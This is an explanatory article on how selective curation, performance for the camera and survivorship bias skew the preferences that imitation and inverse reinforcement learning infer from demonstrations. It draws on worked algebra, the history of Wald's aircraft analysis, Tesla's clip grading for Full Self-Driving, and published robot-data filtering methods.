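# How curation, performing for the record and survivorship distort the values AI systems infer from demonstrations

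## How a system infers values from recorded behaviour, and how the record can mislead it

Developers teach many AI systems with *demonstrations*, which are records of people doing a task, used to teach a system how to do it or what people want. Engineers may steer a robot's arm through a chore and save the movements. A driving system learns from clips of human drivers, and a language model learns from answers that people wrote and from the rankings they gave to other answers. Demonstrations can give evidence of people's values as well as their technique, even if nobody writes those values down as rules. For example, a driver who slows down outside a school gives evidence of how much a child's safety matters compared with a minute of travel time.

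These records are a biased sample of behaviour. Someone chose the good clips, the people in them often knew they were being filmed, and attempts that ended badly tend to be missing. Under the standard model of how choices reflect values, simple algebra gives the size of the resulting error, which can be large enough to reverse the inferred preference.

### Copying actions and inferring rewards

*Imitation learning* trains a system to copy the actions in demonstrations. In its simplest form, the system learns to predict what a person did next from what the camera recorded. The developer adjusts the system until its predictions match the recorded actions, then lets it act on those predictions. This process does not assess whether the actions were good. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that training a robot this way matches the distribution of successful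 behaviour in the dataset and does not directly maximise the robot's expected success, so its performance depends heavily on the quality and mix of the demonstrations.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from observed behaviour to the reward function that would best explain it. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and it formally represents what someone values. It can carry over to a new setting, such as a kitchen that appears in no recording, where a copied sequence of movements may be useless. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats the task as a case of an old problem in decision theory, working out what a person prefers, and keeps the person's preferences strictly separate from their observed behaviour. In the paper's experiments, this let the system find a way of acting that satisfied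 the demonstrator's preferences better than the demonstrator's own behaviour did.

To get from actions to rewards, the system needs an assumption about how the two connect. It would be no good to assume that people always pick the best option, because a single slip would then rule out the true reward function. The usual assumption is *noisily rational choice*: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Written out, the probability that a person in situation s takes action a, given reward function R, is

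P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, R))

where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best action. With only two options and β = 1, an option worth one unit more than its rival gets chosen about 2.7 times as often.

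Bayes' rule does the rest. The system starts with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function and updates it on the demonstrations D:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function gains credibility to the extent that it made the recorded actions likely. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces this method to work by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same choice formula and calls it standard. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), the method needs only the likelihood ratio between any two reward functions, which measures how much better one predicts the data than the other. If two reward functions predict the data equally well, their relative credibility stays the same however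 much data is collected.

Bayes' rule here takes D to be what people did. In practice D is what is left in the dataset.

### Two filters between behaviour and dataset

The behaviour a system learns from depends on how people act when someone records them and on which recordings end up in the dataset.

A *performance effect* is a change in behaviour during recording that occurs because the person knows about the recording, the observer or the learner. For example, someone might wipe a counter that they would otherwise have left until morning. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) note that inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes the demonstrator is doing the task without trying to teach an onlooker.

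Curation and survivorship come afterwards, and both remove recordings. In *curation*, people or programs decide which recordings enter the dataset. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes some programs that retrieve old recordings resembling a target task and others that estimate how much each demonstration helps or harms the robot's later performance. *Survivorship* is the absence of records of attempts that failed or ended badly. It overlaps with curation when someone decides to leave those records out. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) observes that many imitation models train on successful demonstrations, although operators inevitably fail some of the time while collecting data. Records can also be missing without anyone deciding to exclude them, for example when a camera is wrecked before it uploads its footage.

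Much the same problem arises with language models. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies how to learn what users like from traces such as copying an answer. It identifies selection bias as a core difficulty, along with the lack of any definite negative signal. A user who copied nothing may still have liked the answer.

The idea of survivorship is ancient. Diagoras of Melos, asked about paintings of people who had escaped shipwreck, is said to have replied that the drowned, who were far more numerous, had no pictures there. A famous statistical treatment dates from the Second World War. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, worked out how dangerous a hit was to an aircraft using damage data only from the aircraft that came back. Abraham Wald, a statistician in a wartime research group at Columbia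 University, wrote the memoranda around 1943; they reached print in 1980. In one worked example 400 planes fly out and 380 return, 320 of them untouched and 60 with between one and five hits. Every hit in the data is a hit that some plane survived, so a naive reader would conclude that hits are harmless. Wald assumed that enemy fire caused all 20 losses and that each hit was equally likely to bring a plane down. Let q be the chance of surviving a hit. Dividing the share of planes that returned with two hits by q² gives the share that would have taken two hits if no hit could kill, and likewise for the other counts. Those shares must add up to the 20% of planes that did not come home untouched:

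0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of downing the plane.

Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* reviews the evidence and finds that Wald's memoranda are severely technical and don't advise the military on what to do. In the popular story, Wald tells the military to armour the engines, where the returning planes had few holes, but that reasoning comes from the later recollection of a colleague, W. Allen Wallis. Casselman suspects that much of the retelling stems from a 1989 letter to *Nature* by the statistician Stephen Stigler, which attached the label "survivorship bias" to Wald's reasoning about aircraft.

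In Wald's example, he knew that 400 planes had set out. This matters for demonstrations because someone who downloads a robot dataset often has only the demonstrations that were kept, with no record of how many were attempted.

### How far a filter moves an inferred value

Take the simplest case: two options, a and b, and a *retention probability* for each, r(a) and r(b), meaning the chance that a recording of that option stays in the dataset. Suppose retention depends on the option chosen and on nothing else. Set β = 1 for now. Noisily rational choice then implies that, in the full set of recordings,

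ln [P(a) / P(b)] = V(a) − V(b)

where V is the option's value, so the log of the odds is the true value gap. The filter multiplies the share of a by r(a) and the share of b by r(b). In the dataset, therefore, the odds are P(a)r(a) / P(b)r(b). A system that knows nothing of the filter takes the log of those odds and reads it as a value gap:

inferred gap = true gap + ln [r(a) / r(b)]

Suppose a person wipes the kitchen counter in 40% of recordings. Measured in log-odds, the true gap in value between wiping the counter and leaving it is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, a mild preference for leaving it. A reviewer who likes tidy clips keeps 90% of the clips with wiping and 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 recordings, 360 of the 400 with wiping remain, along with 180 of the other 600. Wiping now appears in 67% of the dataset, and the inferred gap is ln(360/180) = +0.69. The reviewer's selection has raised the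 gap by ln 3, or 1.10, which is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

The sign flips when the retention ratio exceeds the odds against wiping, here 1.5 to 1, so even a reviewer who kept 90% of the wiping clips and 59% of the rest would have flipped it. Deleting recordings is harmless in itself, because a reviewer who deletes 70% of everything at random leaves a retention ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero.

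Collecting more data makes the problem worse in one respect, because the system becomes more confident in the wrong answer. If it considers only two reward functions, the true one (gap −0.41) and the false one (gap +0.69), with equal prior odds, then after the 540 clips in the example Bayes' rule gives odds of more than 10³³ to 1 in favour of the false one.

The size of the error depends on β, because the filter shifts the inferred gap in value by ln [r(a)/r(b)] divided by β. The same filter produces a shift of 2.2 units if the system assumes people are erratic (β = 0.5), and 0.55 if it assumes they are reliable (β = 2). In simulations with biased people who compared options, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that estimating β gave better reward inference than fixing it at 1. But changing β only rescales the inferred gap and can't reverse its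 sign, so no choice of β would turn +0.69 back into −0.41.

The formula extends to any number of options, with the filter adding ln r to the value of each. It also extends to whole clips if the system assigns each clip a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as one family of methods does. The reviewer's taste then becomes a term in the reward function that the system attributes to the person on camera.

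Performance effects can be added to the same sum. Suppose the person wipes the counter only 30% of the time when nobody is recording. The log-odds off camera are −0.85, the camera adds 0.44, and the reviewer adds 1.10. The total is again +0.69, and the dataset contains only this total.

If a reviewer keeps no clips of some option, that option's log retention is minus infinity, and the system infers that people would never choose it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied a similar error in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal square, since the word "goal" suggests an end point. The robot assumed that the person had considered every path that would be best under some reward function, so it treated paths the person had never considered as paths the person had rejected.

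### When the damage stays in the constant terms

Economists met this problem well before roboticists did. A random survey of travellers may catch very few users of an unpopular option, so researchers deliberately oversample them. *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* (Hosek, 1979) defines such *choice-based sampling* as selecting a population conditional on the choices it has made. The classic treatment is *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977). A reviewer sorting clips does much the same thing, but the big practical difference is that survey researchers usually set the sampling rates themselves and can write them down.

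The widely used *logit model* treats choice as noisily rational and splits each option's value into a constant for the option itself and terms for measured circumstances such as price or travel time. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) derives the central result in general form. If selection into the sample depends only on the choice made, ignoring it shifts each option's estimated constant by the log of that option's sampling probability and leaves every other parameter unbiased.

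In the kitchen example, the system therefore misjudges the person's baseline taste for wiping but correctly infers the influence of circumstances. Suppose the person wipes 20% of clean counters and 60% of dirty ones. The log-odds of wiping are −1.39 and +0.41, so dirt adds 1.79. After the same reviewer filters the clips, the wiping rates in the dataset are 43% and 82%, with log-odds of −0.29 and +1.50. Both log-odds are too high by 1.10, but dirt still adds 1.79.

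For two options, King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, correct the estimated constant by subtracting ln [(1 − τ)/τ × ȳ/(1 − ȳ)], where τ is the true share of an option and ȳ is its share in the sample. With 40% and 67% from the first example, the correction is again ln 3. It requires the true share, which a filtered dataset does not contain. Reweighting and other remedies also require outside information.

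Accurate estimation of the other parameters depends on the logit form. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) studies the related problem of sampling the options themselves. It attributes the simple correction for that problem to a property of logit, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. In models without that property, the estimate of any parameter can be wrong. Bierlaire and colleagues built an artificial population of 507,600 Swiss travellers who chose between a train, a car and a planned high-speed line. They generated the choices with a *nested* logit, in which some options are closer substitutes than others, and drew 100 samples in which train users made up 60% instead of the true 13%. Standard estimation on these samples got most of the parameters significantly wrong.

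Even in a plain logit, the guarantee fails when retention depends on the circumstances as well as the choice. Suppose the reviewer finds an ignored spill especially ugly and keeps 90% of all wiping clips, 60% of clips where someone leaves a clean counter alone, and 10% of clips where someone leaves a dirty one. The retention ratio is now 1.5 on clean counters and 9 on dirty ones. The apparent effect of dirt doubles from 1.79 to 3.58, so the system infers that people mind dirt far more than they do.

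Selection on outcomes can do this even if nobody has an opinion about wiping. If wiping a crowded counter knocks over and breaks a glass one time in four, and the team discards every clip with a breakage, clips of wiping crowded counters have a retention probability of 0.75. The system then infers that people are slightly reluctant to wipe crowded counters, when they are not. The clips also never show a glass breaking, so if the system estimates risks from them, it will make the more worrying error of treating wiping a crowded counter as perfectly safe.

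Unmeasured factors are even harder to handle. King and Zeng describe a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy subjects from the general population. The patients have cancer, but they also sought care and found the right specialist, and the comparison doesn't separate these differences. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) addresses a related problem, in which the options people face depend on who they are. It proves that a correctly specified model still converges on the right choice probabilities if the recorded traits of the choosers fully account for their preferences, but notes that this condition is hard to satisfy in practice. A video of a stranger's kitchen, for example, records few of the traits that would explain the stranger's preferences.

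### One dataset, several explanations

The kitchen dataset, in which 67% of clips show wiping, fits a person who likes wiping (gap +0.69) and a reviewer who kept everything. It also fits an indifferent person and a reviewer who favoured wiping clips two to one, and it fits what actually happened. All three explanations give the clips the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1, and more clips from the same source cannot separate them. Bierlaire and colleagues state more generally that, in plain logit, the data identify only the sum of an option's constant and its log sampling probability.

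Richer models can partly solve this problem. In the Swiss experiment, a new estimator recovered the sampling term for the car, which shared a nest with the train. For the high-speed line, which was alone in its nest, it could recover only the sum. The method also depends on the analyst having the right nesting structure, which recordings of household chores don't provide. Evidence from outside the dataset, such as a log of what the reviewer deleted, is safer.

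### Ordinary and endorsed behaviour

So far, the "true" gap has meant the one that matches what people do. That is one possible *target*, the thing a developer wants the system to learn. The other is how people think one should behave. The two differ whenever people fall short of their own standards, and noisily rational choice handles this badly because it treats lapses as random noise around a person's real values. Under the formula, someone who leaves the counter dirty every evening because they are tired appears to prefer it dirty.

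*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a system can learn how the demonstrator plans, including any biases, along with the reward. Learning this could work better than relying on a wrong assumption about the bias. But the method required an approximate planner instead of an exact one, which lost much more accuracy than the learning gained.

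A filter can therefore worsen the estimate of one target and improve that of the other. Suppose the person in the kitchen, when asked, says that people should wipe the counter nine times out of ten. The errors below are in log-odds.

| Source of the figure | Share wiping | Log-odds | Error if the target is ordinary behaviour | Error if the target is endorsed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off camera | 30% | −0.85 | 0 | −3.04 |
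| All recordings | 40% | −0.41 | +0.44 | −2.60 |
| Recordings kept | 67% | +0.69 | +1.54 | −1.50 |
| The person's stated standard | 90% | +2.20 | +3.04 | 0 |

Each filter takes the data further from what the person does and closer to what the person approves of, but this effect depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who preferred short clips would drop the wiping and make both errors worse, and one with stricter standards than the person's could overshoot the endorsed figure.

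Some systems need to learn both what people ordinarily do and what people think one should do. A self-driving car has to predict how the drivers around it will ordinarily behave, including when they speed or brake late, but it also has to drive the way people think one should. Clips of careful drivers are suitable for teaching it how to drive, but they mislead it about what other drivers will do.

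## Tesla's selection of clips from good drivers

Tesla teaches its cars to drive from selected clips of this kind. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes, though in customers' cars an attentive driver must supervise it and is responsible for obeying traffic law. For years Tesla's engineers wrote the driving rules by hand. Isaacson (2023), in the biography *Elon Musk*, describes hundreds of thousands of lines of code for tasks such as stopping at red lights and staying between lane markers. In December 2022 Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, proposed to Elon Musk, the chief executive, that a neural network instead choose the car's path by imitating what people had done in similar situations.

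In mid-April 2023, Musk spent 25 minutes in a car that ran on the network with minimal written rules, and came away convinced. That August, he livestreamed a drive with version 12 of FSD. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, Musk said the previous version had over 300,000 lines of driving code and the new one had basically none.

Accounts differ on how much video the project used. Isaacson writes that it had analysed 10 million "frames" by early 2023, while Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach*, an account of a published excerpt, gives the figure as 10 million clips. Clips seems more likely, because Isaacson also writes that the network only got really good after a million and a half clips, and if those contained only 10 million frames, each clip would average about a fifth of a second.

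### How staff graded the clips

Shroff told Isaacson that a network trained this way would not simply drive like the average person, because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Staff, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched the videos and graded them. Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the videos that showed such driving. Musk said during the livestream that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. Tesla Oracle, a fan site, reports that Musk said Tesla also uses a combination of ordinary code and AI to select data.

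Tesla has not published the grading scale, the pass mark, the share of clips that passed or how often two graders agreed. It is also unclear whether Tesla grades drivers or only clips. Isaacson describes grades for videos, whereas Musk spoke on the livestream of data from good drivers. Even a driver with an excellent record has lapses, which would enter the dataset if Tesla took everything that driver did. Grading each clip removes those lapses and also keeps the good moments of bad drivers.

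### The stop-sign problem

What drivers do at stop signs differs widely from what the law requires, and Tesla at first let its cars do as drivers do. In October 2020, when FSD still ran on written rules, Tesla released a feature called "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that had to be met for the feature to work, including that the owner had switched it on, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

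Tesla discussed the feature with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on January 10 and 19, 2022. On January 20 it decided on a recall, which covered 53,822 cars and disabled the feature through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes connected with the feature. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, a page on its website, the company says that it "proactively issued" the recall, although it made the decision the day after its second meeting with NHTSA.

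Engineers had deliberately coded the rolling stop that led to that recall, so clip selection played no part in it. But a network that imitates drivers will learn to roll through stop signs without anyone coding it. In the August 2023 demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign and crossed the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was sitting beside Musk, cited Tesla's data and said that only 0.5% of people stop. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted on it.

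The retention formula shows how strong a filter this would take. A filter multiplies the odds of a full stop by k, the retention probability of a full stop divided by that of a rolling one. Suppose Tesla wanted full stops in 95% of its stop-sign clips (an illustrative figure, since the company has not given one). Then

(0.005 / 0.995) × k = 0.95 / 0.05, so k = 199 × 19 = 3,781

A full stop must be about 3,800 times as likely to stay in the dataset as a rolling stop. Out of a million stop-sign clips, 5,000 would show a full stop. If Tesla kept them all, it could keep only 263 of the other 995,000. A small developer could hardly collect enough clips to do this, but Tesla had almost two million cars on the road to collect from. Tesla could also have reached the same balance by counting each full stop many times in training, or it could have had staff film new ones. Musk did not say which method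 Tesla used.

The 0.5% figure is uncertain. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk first said 5% before being corrected, and at 5% the required ratio falls to 361. The article also describes the statistic as the share of drivers who come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs. On that reading, a driver who stops fully nine times out of ten would fall outside the 0.5%, and full stops could be much more common than the calculation assumes.

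A system that inferred a reward function from the filtered clips, as in the kitchen example, would wrongly conclude that these drivers prefer full stops to rolling ones. With β = 1, the true value of a full stop minus that of a rolling stop is −5.3, but the system would infer +2.9. The filter therefore shifts the inferred gap by 8.2, compared with 1.1 for the reviewer who liked tidy kitchens.

Even a filter this strong may not produce the behaviour that regulators want. Suppose drivers stop fully at 2% of busy intersections and 0.1% of empty ones, and about a fifth of intersections are busy, so the average is about 0.5%. If Tesla keeps full stops at 3,781 times the rate of rolling ones everywhere, the share of full stops rises to 99% at busy intersections but only 79% at empty ones. A network that reproduced those proportions would still roll through one empty intersection in five. To reach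 95% at both, Tesla would need a ratio of about 19,000 for empty intersections and about 930 for busy ones. Equal shares would fit the law, which makes no exception for empty roads, but the clips would then contain no sign that drivers take more care when someone is coming.

### Whose values the car expresses

The drivers in the clips overwhelmingly roll through stop signs. The graders then apply Musk's standard of the five-star Uber driver. Passengers award those stars, and they may care more about a smooth, prompt ride than a complete stop. If the 0.5% figure is roughly right, nearly all five-star drivers roll through stop signs too, so a grader who follows the instruction has little reason to reject a smooth roll. The retention ratio would then be close to 1, and drivers in the selected clips would still stop fully only about 0.5% of the time. This may be why Tesla had to train the full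 stop separately.

The people who supervise the car also influence how it drives. Musk made miles driven per human intervention the team's main measure of progress, and engineers worked on whatever kept making drivers take over. Taking over during a frightening merge lowers that number, but speeding doesn't if the driver is happy to allow it. On the April 2023 drive, Musk tapped the accelerator because the car seemed to be yielding too much at a four-way stop.

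Tesla applied the law at stop signs because regulators insisted, but may have disregarded it at some other signs. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former workers who labelled clips for Tesla's driver-assistance software. Some recalled being told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* notes that seven described a more relaxed attitude to road rules at times. One former worker guessed that the aim was for the car to "drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules". These are workers' recollections, and they concern how staff labelled clips, not how Tesla chose them. If they are accurate, Tesla deliberately preserved some human habits of ignoring signs while correcting drivers' habits at stop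 signs.

The argument for choosing clips is that the car should not copy ordinary driving. By Elluswamy's figure, a representative sample would teach it to roll through 199 out of 200 stop signs, and it would also learn to speed and tailgate about as often as people do. Leaving the sample unfiltered would also favour some drivers' values, those of the people who roll through stop signs. After the 2022 recall, Tesla could hardly ship a car that copied them.

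The objection to this selection is that graders' tastes shape how the car drives, and nobody outside the company can examine them. The rule about stop signs is public, but no statute settles how long to wait for a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb, so a grader's idea of good manners can decide it. Publicity also seems to have influenced which problems got attention. InsideEVs cites an earlier Business Insider report that managers told labelling staff to prioritise flaws encountered by Musk and by people who post driving videos online. *Why Tesla's AI trainers don't trust its self-driving tech*, a Reuters investigation (Kirkham and Levy, 2026), reports that an effort on railway crossings followed news stories about Teslas failing to stop at them.

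Clips chosen for good driving could mislead a car about other drivers, so that it pulls out expecting cross traffic to come to a full stop. This danger is probably smaller in Tesla's case, because the grade applies only to the car carrying the cameras. The clips can still show other cars rolling through stop signs, unless their driving spoils the clip. Tesla also has the unfiltered fleet data, since Elluswamy quoted a figure from it.

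For the car's own driving, then, the case for selecting clips from good drivers is stronger than the case against, but would be easier to accept if Tesla published its criteria.

### Obedience to traffic law since the recall

A car can break the law because it learned a bad habit, because someone chose an aggressive setting, or because it misread the road. In the 2023 demonstration, Musk also had to stop the car from driving through a red light. According to Electrek, the car had detected a green light meant for another lane. This looks like a perception error and has little to do with anyone's values. None of the findings below shows that Tesla's choice of clips caused a violation.

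Regulators had concerns beyond stop signs before version 12 existed. In February 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because FSD could misbehave around intersections and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved cars that entered an intersection on red or moved into an opposing lane. Many of the reports were drivers' complaints that the agency had not yet tested, but it concluded that FSD's commands had led to violations in some incidents. In December NHTSA asked Tesla to report by January 19, 2026 how consistently the system obeys the relevant traffic laws (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

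According to The Star's *US probes driver assistance software in 2.9 million Tesla vehicles* (2025), NHTSA understood that Tesla had addressed the problem at an intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where several of the incidents took place. The article also reports that Tesla issued an FSD update in the week the investigation became public.

Tesla's broader defence cites crash rates. According to The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026), the company has said that FSD requires active supervision and that its statistics show fewer problems per mile than human drivers have. A former Tesla engineer disputes those statistics. Even if they are right, they don't show whether the software obeys the law. Tesla knew of no crashes from the rolling stop but still had to remove it.

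Speeding seems the most plausible case of a learned or chosen habit. Five former labelling staff told Kirkham and Levy that clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and managers treated this as a low priority. One recalled cars exceeding limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". Tesla did not respond to Reuters. In September 2026 an independent Belgian road-safety group also found that FSD frequently exceeded speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is prohibited. But the Claims Journal headline *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) suggests that at least some of the speeding may come from faulty perception.

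In July 2025 a Tesla in New Jersey failed to stop at a stop sign and hit another car, killing its driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged. That confirmation does not establish whether the system was FSD or the older Autopilot, or why the car did not stop.

The newest complaint concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver to hold responsible. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that the cars speed past schools. The agency estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists no crashes. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency has until about January 21, 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

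## Filtering robot demonstrations by quality

Tesla's graders judge driving by eye, and the company keeps its criteria private. Many robotics researchers instead choose which recordings to keep using formulas they have published, so outsiders can work out what each formula rewards. The formulas are meant to make robots succeed more often, and several do. They also tend to remove slow, hesitant or unusual behaviour, some of which may reflect what the operators cared about.

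### Why teleoperated data varies

In *teleoperation*, a person steers a robot remotely, and the robot's movements become the demonstration. The operator may use a phone, a virtual-reality controller or a space mouse, which is a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. None of these feels like using one's own hand, and some people control the robot much better than others.

Much of the later work on filtering uses a benchmark called Robomimic, introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The researchers had people steer simulated robot arms with smartphones. For most tasks, one dataset contains 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator, and another contains 300 by six operators. The researchers classed two of the six as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse".

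In a task called Can, the arm moves a drink can between bins. A simple imitation learner succeeded at it 83% of the time after training on the better operators' 100 demonstrations and 57% after training on the worse operators' 100. On Square, where the arm fits a nut over a rod, the figures were 59% and 22%. But demonstrations that worsen one learner's performance can improve another's. Adding the worse operators' Square demonstrations to the better ones' lowered the simple learner's success rate from 59% to 47%, but raised the rate for a network with a memory of earlier steps from 66% to 73%.

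The labels "better" and "worse" rate operators rather than individual runs, so a weak operator's best run still counts as "worse". All 300 runs in the mixed Can and Square datasets succeeded, including the "worse" ones. Mandlekar and colleagues point to the time a run takes as a rough measure of its quality. On Can, the worse operators took 304 steps on average, about 15 seconds, and the better ones took 143. Time is a fair guess at quality for beginners steering an arm with a phone, but using it means treating slowness as incompetence.

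### Scoring a demonstration by its effect on the robot

The most direct way to find out whether a demonstration helps is to delete it, retrain the robot and compare its performance. Doing this for hundreds of demonstrations would take far too long. *Influence functions* approximate the answer by estimating how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use them to trace a robot's successes and failures back to its training data. They train the robot on everything, then let it attempt the task, 100 times in simulation or 25 times on real hardware, and give each attempt τ a return R(τ) of +1 for success or −1 for failure. For each demonstrated action, they estimate how much extra training weight on it would raise the probability of each action the robot took. The score of a demonstration ξ is then

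score(ξ) = average over attempts τ of [ R(τ)/H × Σ influence of (s, a) on (s′, a′) ]

where H is the number of steps, and the sum pairs every demonstrated action a in situation s with every attempted action a′ in situation s′. A demonstration scores well if it made successful attempts likelier and badly if it made failures likelier. The developer drops the lowest scorers.

The three real-robot tasks posed different problems:

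- In Figure-8, the arm tied a rope in a simplified cleat hitch, and the demonstrations varied in quality. CUPID removed poor runs. Success rose by 38%, averaged over filtering existing data and choosing new data.
- In TuckBox, the arm tucked a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by first picking it up and moving it. Sliding demonstrations outnumbered the others two to one. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. A robot trained on everything always slid the bin and always failed. After CUPID shifted the data towards picking up, it succeeded in 84–88% of attempts.
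- In Bookshelf, the arm had to pull a book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background, so the robot partly learned to go by the background, and it sometimes sent the upper book falling. CUPID removed many of the misleading runs, and success rose from 44% to 84%.

Agia and colleagues also tested a version that gave half the weight to a separate quality score, which penalises demonstrations with erratic influence. This helped with the knot, but in TuckBox it marked the pick-and-place runs as low quality because their motion varied more, and the robot went back to sliding. On Robomimic, robots trained on CUPID's choices did at least as well as those trained on a rival filter's, even though the rival kept the demonstrations with the best human quality labels, which suggests that the demonstrations people rate highest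 are not always the most useful for training.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the robot's attempts with a small set of demonstrations of the desired behaviour, ten of them in one simulated test. For each recorded action, they compute the change it would make to the network's parameters and compare this with the change each action in the small set would make. The closest match gives the action's score, and a run's score is the average over its actions. They report success rates up to 23.2% higher in simulation and 30.0% higher on real robots than with earlier filters that looked for similar states and actions. When they selected individual actions instead of whole runs, the resulting data had too many grasping moments and lost reaching movements and other strategies that worked.

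Scoring whole demonstrations one at a time can still fill a dataset with near-duplicates. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives extra credit to demonstrations whose effects on the robot's attempts differ from those of the demonstrations already chosen. It selected 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to supplement ten real ones. The average success rate on three real tasks was 86%, compared with 73% using CUPID's selection and 26% using all 1,200.

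### Scoring smoothness

Smoothness scores can be computed from the recorded movement alone, whereas influence functions require a trained robot and CUPID also requires test runs. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) proposes RINSE, a method based on the finding that skilled human movement is smooth. The paper classes tremor, hesitation and equipment faults alike as noisy execution.

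RINSE has two scores. *Spectral arc length* (SAL) uses only the speed of the robot's hand. A Fourier transform splits the speed record into slow and fast oscillations, and the score is minus the length of the curve that plots the log-strength L of each oscillation against its frequency f:

SAL = −Σ √[(f_k − f_{k−1})² + (L_k − L_{k−1})²]

One clean reach gives a short curve and a score closer to zero. Stops and starts make the curve longer and more jagged.

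*Trajectory-envelope distance* (TED) splits the hand's path wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact, fits a smooth curve to each piece, and averages the distance between the path and the curve. Splitting the path at these points keeps the unavoidable jolt of a grasp from counting against the operator.

| Task | Demonstrations kept | Success with all data | Success with SAL | Success with TED |
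|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 39% | 55% | 46% |
| Square (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 76% | 72% | 75% |
| Tool Hang (simulated) | 100 of 200 | 63% | 71% | 58% |
| Push Block (real) | 100 of 200 | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Pick and Place (real) | 40 of 80 | 76% | 68% | 76% |

The largest simulated gain, 16 percentage points, came on Transport, in which two arms pass a hammer between them. The 20-point gain on Push Block was a difference between 17 and 22 successes in 25 trials, which could be due to chance. But training on three random halves of the same data gave an average success rate of only 59%, so the ranking probably did help.

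Sojib, Arthanat and Begum offer an even simpler score in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (May 2026). They apply a Fourier transform to the hand's position along each of three axes, square the strength of every frequency, and add up the results. The total, W, is supposed to be low for smooth expert motion and high for jerky motion. Ranking a dataset takes about ten seconds, compared with six hours for CUPID. On a set of demonstrations of the Can task by 15 non-experts, dropping the worst-scoring half raised the success rate from 31% to 86%. The average over eight simulated comparisons rose from 58% to 74%.

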